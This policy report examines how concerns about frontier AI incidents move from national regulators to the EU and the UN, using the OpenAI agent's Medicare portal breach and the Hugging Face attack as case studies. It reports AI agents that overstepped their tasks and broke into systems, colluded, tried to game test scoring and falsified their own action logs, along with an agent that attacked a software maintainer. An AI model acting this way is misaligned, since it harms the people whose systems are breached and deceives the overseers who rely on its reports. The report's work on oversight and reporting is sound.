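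The other countries that the IAEA's Board reported to the UN Security Council allow a modest check on these conditions. Libya and Romania had governments that wanted to disclose what they or their predecessors had done, and both cooperated. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. The Board had satellite images and uranium traces as evidence, but Russia and China opposed the referral and the Security Council took no action. North Korea, which the Board reported in 1993, went on to build nuclear weapons. All four cases fit the conditions on home-state consent and on decisions that allies can block, but they don't test whether the conditions hold in aviation or health. The list's main weakness also remains, which is that anyone who draws up conditions already knowing the results will tend to find a pattern.

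The list is therefore more useful for spotting likely obstacles than for predicting success. A government planning to escalate a concern could check which of the five conditions are missing. If the accused can block the decision and no means of pressure works without its consent, these cases give little reason to expect more than a discussion.

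## What national and state authorities can do with a concern

A government that wants to take a concern to the EU or the UN needs to know what happened, and the first authority to hear of the concern usually has to find out. How much it can learn depends largely on where the developer is. An American or Chinese regulator can require a domestic company to hand over records, while the government of another country where the harm happened may only be able to request them. Few laws require any of these authorities to tell a foreign or international body about the concern.

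### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to National Law Review, the term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings.

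Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) applies the duty only to large developers, while National Law Review applies it to all frontier developers. The statute supports the second reading, but it lets the attorney general seek fines only from large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation.

Members of the public can also report incidents (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). The law does not appear to limit this to Californians, so a foreign victim could probably file a report directly. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Outsiders rarely see this internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

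The law is much less help to anyone abroad. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the office or the attorney general may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list includes no foreign government or international body. If a Californian company's model injured people in Lisbon, the report could go to state and federal authorities, but the Portuguese government would hear of it only if a federal official chose to pass it on. Before sharing a report, the office or the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

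New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a safety incident to the state. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Under Illinois's SB 315, an outside auditor can discover that a company is ignoring its own safety plan before anyone is harmed, which gives officials evidence to support a concern. Neither measure is known to give state officials a channel to a foreign or international body. Their future, like that of SB 53, depends on whether Congress overrides state AI laws.

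### Federal powers in the United States

On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The FTC can require a company to produce documents or testimony by issuing civil investigative demands, which a court can enforce. It has no general mandate for AI safety, so it has to look for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promised careful testing and then skipped it would be easier to pursue than one that had promised nothing. The investigation is at step three of the outcome scale, "investigated".

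The FTC also has the clearest legal channel abroad of any American authority covered here. The U.S. SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets it share confidential files with foreign law enforcement agencies investigating similar practices, provided they keep the files confidential. It can also use its compulsory powers on a foreign agency's behalf. Australia's consumer regulator could therefore ask the FTC to demand records from OpenAI if it had grounds to suspect that the company had misled Australians. The Act's definition of a foreign agency includes some multinational organisations made up of states, which might cover the European Commission. But the FTC can refuse a request, and it must consider whether helping would serve the American public interest. The Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

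Congress can investigate a company without suspecting it of breaking the law. Its committees can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, but they cannot order a developer to change a model. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. No law requires committees to send their findings abroad, but foreign regulators can use any findings that committees publish.

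State attorneys general can demand documents and go to court. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and broke consumer protection and children's online safety laws (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). The case has little to do with escaped agents, but a lawsuit can make internal documents public, and those could later support other concerns. An attorney general has no general duty to inform a foreign authority.

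The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP described it as a way for the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord, but the FTC has often treated broken public promises as deception, so a company that ignored its commitments might still face a case under ordinary consumer law. The accord is not known to include any arrangement for informing other governments.

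### China's regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China has wider powers over developers than any American agency. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The regulator can also order the company to correct or suspend the service.

China also has much shorter reporting deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules cover damage to networks and data, and whoever runs the affected network must report it. A developer whose agent broke into somebody else's system might therefore not have to report it, and a dangerous result in a laboratory test probably would not count as an incident.

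China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies and individuals in the country from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. Those authorities can answer foreign requests for data under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. Separate rules from 2021 bar people from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. An engineer in Hangzhou who sent the EU's AI Office evidence of a concern about a Chinese model could be breaking the law.

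No known Chinese law requires regulators to notify a foreign or international body about an AI incident. In practice, such bodies can get evidence of a problem with a Chinese developer only if Beijing agrees to share it or foreigners discover the problem themselves. Discovery by foreigners is plausible because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can test.

### The United Kingdom's testing institute

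The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, is one of the few public bodies able to test frontier models in depth. The government set it up in 2023 and said then that it was not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before a model's release. It can publish its findings, report them to ministers and suggest fixes, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model, order a company to fix one or stop a release.

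This works while developers value the institute's opinion. Developers get free expert testing, and the institute sees models sooner than a regulator relying on legal demands might. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a company that dislikes the results can decline the next test. With the company's consent, the institute can take a concern up to step three, but it cannot go beyond that step.

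The institute also works with its foreign counterparts by agreement. It belongs to an international network that includes Australia, Japan, the European Union and the United States, and in late 2024 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with the American institute. No statute requires it to pass on a concern or sets out when it should, and its promises to developers may limit what it can share.

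Other British authorities have legal powers over parts of the problem. The Information Commissioner can fine a company that mishandles personal data, and the police can investigate hacking. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can share information with foreign regulators that ministers have listed. Parliament could write a similar clause for frontier AI, but it has not yet given the institute any statutory powers that the clause could be added to.

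### Australia and the Medicare portal

When an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics, Australia had no law that specifically required AI companies to report incidents. The agent was researching public medical spending during an internal test and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but it found no sign that the agent had opened patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

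In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the sequence below from these messages. The dates are Australian and may be a day later than American ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
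| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells reporters in New York, where it is still the 23rd | 97 |

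OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, nearly twice the time that California's SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident. That law probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt. The company said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox for public tips about security flaws. Albanese called both the delay and the choice of mailbox unacceptable, and told Altman so.

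The government lost time as well. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency rated the impact as "low", and a briefing for the minister responsible said the breach had no regulatory implications. By 18 September the minister's staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The agency's security chief said he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anybody had told it.

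A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in early October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported three other admissions that matter for future cases:

- OpenAI's agents had gained access to data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.
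- The company had waited because it wanted more facts, and now thought it better to give notice with partial information.
- The Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Kwon also said OpenAI would welcome a mandatory reporting scheme. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no incidents of its own involving Australian government websites. The committee could not independently check either company's account.

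On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice, summarised in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

The government announced its own plans on 10 November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies. It intends to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, and to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*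 reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue. The review was more cautious. Bot Mutiny quotes it as recommending only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It also recommended that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. The government has not released the review's findings.

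OpenAI has faced no penalty. The Australian Federal Police said in November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that it had not opened a criminal investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Within Australia, the case stands at step three of the outcome scale. The government has decided to change its laws but has made no formal decision about OpenAI's conduct. The company's apology and the extra monitoring it says it has introduced were voluntary. No regional or global body is known to have taken up the case, so it has no place on the scale above the national level. Albanese disclosed the breach while he was in New York for the General Assembly, on the day the Security Council discussed AI safety, but he did so at a press conference.

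Australian law lets authorities pass a concern abroad but does not require them to. The Signals Directorate can cooperate with foreign agencies that its minister has approved, and the police can request evidence from the United States under a treaty on criminal matters. The AI Safety Institute belongs to the same network as its British counterpart. None of these channels leads to a body that can give OpenAI orders about its models.

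### What an affected state can get

The portal's logs were in Australia, and the agency's staff used them to check OpenAI's account of what the agent did on the portal. But OpenAI held the records of the agent's instructions and of what else it or similar agents had tried. The Signals Directorate helped to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, which took place five days later.

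A Californian or federal authority could have issued a legal demand instead of waiting for an appointment. Australia could have used its treaty route only if the police had opened a criminal investigation, which they never did, and the US Justice Department would still have had to act on the request. Australia could also have asked the FTC for help with a consumer case, but no such request is known.

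OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, and the planned law would apply to frontier companies operating there, but the penalties may not deter them. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, thinks it "almost impossible to fine them enough" and wants executives to be criminally liable.

The government also hopes companies will train models in Australia, which it believes would give it more "access and influence". Training there would bring more staff and records within reach of Australian courts, but it would also give the government a reason to be lenient with companies whose investment it wants.

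The Australian parliamentary committee's final report proposes giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The report also suggests that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. If Australia made such testing a condition of doing business, it could supply some of the compulsion that the British institute lacks.

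A home state's powers help other countries only if it chooses to use them. No American authority is known to have demanded anything from OpenAI on Australia's behalf. Relations between the two countries were already strained because Washington had criticised Australia's social media ban for children and its other rules for technology companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A government in Australia's position might expect a request for help to become part of a trade dispute.

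### Whether domestic capacity should come first

The Medicare case is a good argument for addressing weaknesses at home before turning to anyone else. Australia's systems did not detect the breach, its staff missed the first warning, and the people who knew most about AI were among the last to hear. A government with these weaknesses has little evidence to bring to an international body and may be tempted to blame a foreign company for failures it could have fixed itself. Reporting rules, trained investigators and secure servers are useful whatever happens abroad, and a government can put them in place without other countries' approval.

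Even the domestic plan could be hard to staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. Most other countries are in a worse position than Australia, which is rich and has an AI safety institute and a large intelligence agency. The World Internet Conference found that few countries have settled arrangements for reporting incidents, which suggests that many might have to wait a long time if capacity had to come first.

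More capacity would not have solved the main problem, which was missing information. Better monitoring might have caught the agent in June, but it would not have shown Australia what was in OpenAI's records or whether the company's agents had done the same thing in other countries. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. No single victim could see that pattern, and even a national regulator with excellent staff would have needed the company, its home state or a body covering many countries to reveal it.

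Before a government can escalate a concern, it needs a few inexpensive things: an official whose job is to receive reports, a rule about whom to notify next, and a legal deadline for developers to report. It does not need its own laboratory for testing frontier models, because it can share one with other governments. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had applied to the Medicare breach from the date of OpenAI's record, the Australian government would have heard in mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The report would still have been of limited use if OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

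## When an AI incident should be reported across borders

OpenAI largely decided for itself whom to tell about the Medicare breach, and when. Gomez, Ball and colleagues found no working criteria for when an incident needs an international response, so they published their own in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The breach is a useful test of these criteria because nobody could have designed them to fit it.

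### The eight criteria as a procedure

An assessor works through a series of questions and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means calling for an international response. "Alert" means sending other countries a warning or offering help, and "discard" means taking no international action. The questions come in this order:

1. **Causation.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If it clearly did not, discard. If nobody is sure, keep the case open while someone finds out.
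2. **Scope.** Do the rules leave out this use of AI, as many leave out defence? The authors propose leaving out nothing.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? One "yes" is enough to escalate, even if nobody has come to harm.
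4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? If so, assess their harm together. "Recent" means about 30 days for a technical cause such as a shared model, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, such as physical injury, financial loss or loss of privacy? If it reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any of them, escalate.
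6. **Spread.** Has the incident done confirmed harm in two or more countries? If so, escalate. If harm is still spreading across a border, escalate when stopping it takes action abroad or when it cannot be undone, and otherwise alert.
7. **Irreversibility.** Has the incident done permanent damage in one country that has consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Did the incident come close to severe harm through a fault that other developers or countries may share? If so, alert. If not, discard.

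The initial list had 27 candidate questions. Intent was dropped, for example, because an assessor rarely knows it early on, and other countries may need to respond whether or not anyone meant harm.

The seventh question is the hardest to answer quickly, so it is divided into four. Can someone stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state, and repair the wider effects on society? Each is scored from 0 (fully recoverable) to 1 (not recoverable). If nobody can regain control, the scores for restoration and repair are automatically 1.

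Suppose someone has planted false material in a model's training data. The developer can block the source within hours, so the first score is close to 0. But removing what the model has already learned may mean retraining it, at a cost that makes the damage permanent in practice. The assessor starts with the worst score consistent with the evidence and revises it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when damage is uncertain and may be permanent, keeping options open until more is known has value.

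### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents, nine of them from a public database. They chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk and to include awkward cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often real incidents would need escalating. They also changed details, such as the number of people affected, to see when the result would change.

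| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database with about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
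| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospital admissions and deaths | Escalate | Spread across borders, irreversible harm |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Hazard that other agents may share |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | No established link to AI |
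| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user's violent chats before the user carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made fake news | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

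The procedure worked best for single events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. It did much worse with the Grok images and the psychological harm. The severity scale measures damage that is easy to count, and according to the paper, neither case reached level 4 in any one category. An assessor cannot add up moderate harm across several categories, or give a case more weight because the victims are children. Both cases still escalated because they crossed borders.

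The time limits on patterns also caused trouble because investigators connected the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, and the procedure has no way to reopen a window that has closed. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors made the connection, so better reporting by AI developers would not have revealed it.

The paper does not always follow its own rules. Its second criterion excludes no field, yet it discards the Israeli case for being military. It had given that case a provisional severity of 5, which was enough for escalation under its written procedure. It also discards the ricin plot, although nobody knew whether the suspect had used AI and the first criterion requires assessors to keep such cases open. It is also inconsistent about the Grok case, crediting the severity criterion with catching it in one passage and calling that criterion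 "essentially non-functional" for such harm in another.

These slips matter because the same people wrote the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results. They had no independent answer to compare the results with, so "escalate" could not be shown to be wrong. One author also works at The Future Society, which helps run the Red Lines campaign and so has a stake in stronger international action. The authors acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. A more informative test would be to give the same ten files to officials in several countries, separately, and count how often they agree.

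### Four faults in the reporting laws

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They describe three faults in how these laws define a reportable incident, and a shorter companion paper adds a fourth. For SB 53, they mostly cite section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which is part of the law's whistleblower protections. This report uses the very similar definition in the Business and Professions Code, because a developer's duty to report comes from that code.

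#### Waiting for confirmed harm

If someone steals the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 makes the developer report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The thief might use the model a year later in another country, and the developer might never find out. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on what the incident leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
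- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Europe, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than the AI Act by asking developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, so European lawmakers have a precedent for a rule about harm that has not happened yet.

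The authors also use the Canadian shooting to argue for earlier reporting. It is a weak example, since their own procedure discards it.

#### Judging each incident alone

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". Ten linked incidents that each seriously injured six people would injure 60 in total, but none would reach the threshold. The AI Act has no rule for adding incidents together either.

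Europe's financial sector does have such a rule. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), most financial firms must treat repeated technology failures as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the thresholds. Those thresholds include:

- more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 clients
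- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more member states
- costs of more than €100,000.

Gomez and colleagues list these figures without fully explaining how they combine. The incident must affect a critical service and must normally meet at least two of the thresholds, but a successful malicious break-in that may lead to data loss doesn't have to meet a second threshold.

#### Thresholds that nobody can test in time

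An engineer reading a model's logs can see that it produced insulting answers about an ethnic group, but a court could take years to decide whether those answers infringed an EU obligation protecting fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes for such legal judgments before an incident happens.

The authors accept that numerical thresholds also have limits. An incident that seriously injured exactly 50 people would fall short of SB 53's threshold, and no number captures every kind of harm. It would be sensible to use numerical thresholds to trigger a quick first report and keep the broader legal wording for incidents they miss.

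#### Treating a continuing harm as one event

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems. Anthropic's researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in roughly one in 50 to one in 70.

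A law that requires reports of individual events has no good way to handle figures like these. Treating the ongoing problem as a reason to escalate would keep the case open permanently, but otherwise nobody has to report that the problem is getting worse. Banks also face constant fraud, so their supervisors look for losses above an agreed normal range.

A regulator could similarly require chatbot companies to report a rise from 0.07% to 0.09%. With the same number of users, that would mean about 140,000 more people showing signs of serious problems each week. But companies would first have to measure these signs in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories, and each decides for itself what level is normal.

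### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents it had meant to keep apart began communicating on 8 July, and on 11 July they started attacking Hugging Face. Most of the activity had ended by 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the European Commission before its models' role became public, and described the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

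Three people from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, wrote the outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale.

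METR took no payment for the review, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The reviewers spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the reviewers say they noted in it any removal that was important to their conclusions. Because OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, the review can't establish whether the company should have recognised its agents sooner, which matters more for reporting than the agents' motives do.

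### The breach under three sets of rules

The comparison below lists the eight criteria in order, with the nearest equivalent to each in SB 53 and in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The comparison is this report's own, and neither OpenAI nor any regulator has endorsed it.

| Question | Eight criteria | SB 53 | AI Act definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to cause it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
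| Is it in scope? | Yes | Yes, OpenAI is a frontier developer | Disputed, because it began in a test |
| Is there an immediate trigger? | Arguably, loss of control | Arguably, deceiving the developer | None |
| Is it part of a pattern? | Probably, with hindsight | No such test | No such test |
| Was the harm severe enough? | Probably below level 4 | No known deaths or injuries, or damage near $1 billion | Not on the public evidence |
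| Did harm cross borders? | Not confirmed | No such test | No such test |
| Was there permanent harm affecting other countries? | None known | No such test | Irreversibility counts only for critical infrastructure |
| Was it a near miss? | Probably | No such test | No such test |
| **Result** | **Escalate, or at least alert** | **Report only if the deception clause applies** | **Probably no duty to report** |

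Whether the breach leads to escalation or only an alert depends mostly on the third criterion. Until 20 July OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, so it could hardly have confirmed that it was able to stop them. On that reading, the breach should be escalated. But Gomez and colleagues were more lenient in their own test, deciding that the coding agent's developer could still have intervened although nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. If OpenAI gets the same benefit of the doubt, and nobody confirms harm in a second country, the result is probably an alert. The stricter reading is better, because the ability to stop an agent is of little use to a company that doesn't know it needs to.

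The pattern criterion is clearer, but only in retrospect. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, within even the shortest time limit. Both incidents involved agents going beyond their tasks during OpenAI's tests, but in July only OpenAI could have connected them.

It is also unclear whether this was a near miss, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and METR does not know why. Luck may have limited the damage as much as any safeguard did, which is a good reason to warn other developers. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

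The falsified records are the best argument that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. The law's deception clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not dishonesty. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system rather than its safety controls, or that small falsifications do not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the clause applied and the 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. Outsiders cannot use California's public records law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

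In Europe, the AI Act's definition probably did not cover the breach, but the code of practice probably did. OpenAI has signed the code, and a five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have given it until 25 July to report. If the agents had broken into a critical system at a European bank and put its data at risk, the bank would probably have had to report the break-in under DORA. Whether a break-in by the same agents creates a legal duty to report can therefore depend on whose systems they enter.

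### The cost of reporting too much

Lower reporting thresholds would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but also many incidents that no foreign government needs to know about. Suppose developers report 5,000 incidents a year, of which 20 need an international response. An assessor who recognises 95% of those 20 and wrongly escalates 5% of the rest would pass on 19 important cases and 249 unimportant ones. Only about one in 14 of the escalated cases would need a response, and the staff receiving them would soon learn to expect false alarms. If the assessor wrongly escalated only 1% of the rest, the share would rise to more than one in four.

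The sixth of the eight criteria would make this worse, because it escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however small the harm. If a shopping chatbot overcharged one customer in Spain and another in Portugal by a few euros, the procedure as written would call for an international response. DORA avoids this because it normally requires another sign that the incident is serious, besides an effect in two member states. Requiring at least level 3 harm would fix most of the problem in the AI procedure. The Grok images would still qualify for escalation, because the paper rates their combined severity at level 3.

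Gomez and colleagues recognise that escalating weak cases can cause needless alarm and damage trust in the process. Their "alert" result helps, since an unnecessary warning does much less harm than an unnecessary emergency response. It would help more if near misses and loosely related incidents went to technical staff first, and ministers heard only about cases those staff had checked.

Reporting can also discourage companies from being open. METR admits it knew that a critical report might make developers less willing to invite outside researchers, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. If this worried reviewers whom a developer had invited, companies will worry more about a report that goes to several governments at once.

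Making reports compulsory solves only part of this problem. In the companion paper, Gomez and her co-authors argue for compulsory reporting because developers can usually see a danger first and have the least reason to disclose it. But SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a company that monitors its agents less will discover fewer. Developers therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report. Regulators could also promise not to use a prompt report of a near miss as grounds for a fine, much as aviation investigators avoid assigning blame. They could still penalize companies that conceal near misses.

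### The lack of a shared definition

Countries cannot compare incident reports if they define incidents differently. In 2023 the OECD surveyed existing definitions of an AI incident and found that they differed on basic points, such as whether AI has to be the main cause and whether anyone has to suffer harm. In 2024 it proposed defining an "AI incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. It also uses "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster" for worse cases.

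The OECD has since classified near misses as hazards, because experts could not reliably distinguish them from other events that did no harm. This is a problem for the eighth criterion, which requires an assessor to make that distinction soon after an incident.

Other organisations define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, includes alleged harm and some events that nearly caused harm, but excludes purely theoretical flaws. The Future Society distinguishes incidents, emergencies and crises by how fast they move and how far they spread. An event can be a "serious incident" under EU rules without being a "critical safety incident" under California's, or vice versa. For example, if a model caused serious pollution but hurt nobody, the event could be a serious incident in the EU, while California would probably not require a report unless the damage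 exceeded $1 billion.

The public data are not good enough to make up for these differences. The OECD's incident monitor goes through more than 150,000 news articles a day, but the OECD does not verify them and they come disproportionately from English-language outlets. When researchers reviewed the AI Incident Database in 2024, only 214 of its more than 750 incidents had been labelled under one of the main systems for classifying harm. The developer is unknown in more than a third of recent incidents. A regulator using this material would struggle to tell whether three similar incidents involved the same model.

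In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend starting with working definitions, even if imperfect, and improving them with use. That is more realistic than waiting for a treaty, and the OECD's two terms are a reasonable start. But the terms do not bind developers, and China is not an OECD member. Governments would have to write the terms into national law to change what companies report. The United States and China would also have to use compatible terms in any system for warning each other.

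## From national authorities to regional bodies

The European Union is the only region whose institutions can question a frontier developer, order it to change a model, and fine it. Under the EU AI Act, a concern can reach the Commission's AI Office in six ways, depending on who raises it.

### Six ways to reach the AI Office

| Route | Who may use it | What the AI Office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident report | Providers (developers that put a model on the market) of models with systemic risk | No set response |
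| Complaint under Article 85 | Any person or organisation, about an AI system | Take it into account |
| Complaint under Article 89 | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | No set response |
| Whistleblower report | People with a professional connection to a provider | Protect the person's identity; no duty to open a case |
| Request from a national authority | Authorities that enforce the Act in member states | Supply relevant information within 30 days if missing model data has stalled a high-risk case; otherwise it may decline |
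| Qualified alert under Article 90 | The EU scientific panel, by majority vote | Decide within two weeks whether to act |

Developers are the only ones on this list who must come forward. The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
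- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

A company that has signed the code then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Non-signatories still have to report, but they can argue about how much delay is "undue".

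National authorities will also receive incident reports from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers will report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority must notify the Commission. The Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). But lawmakers have since postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

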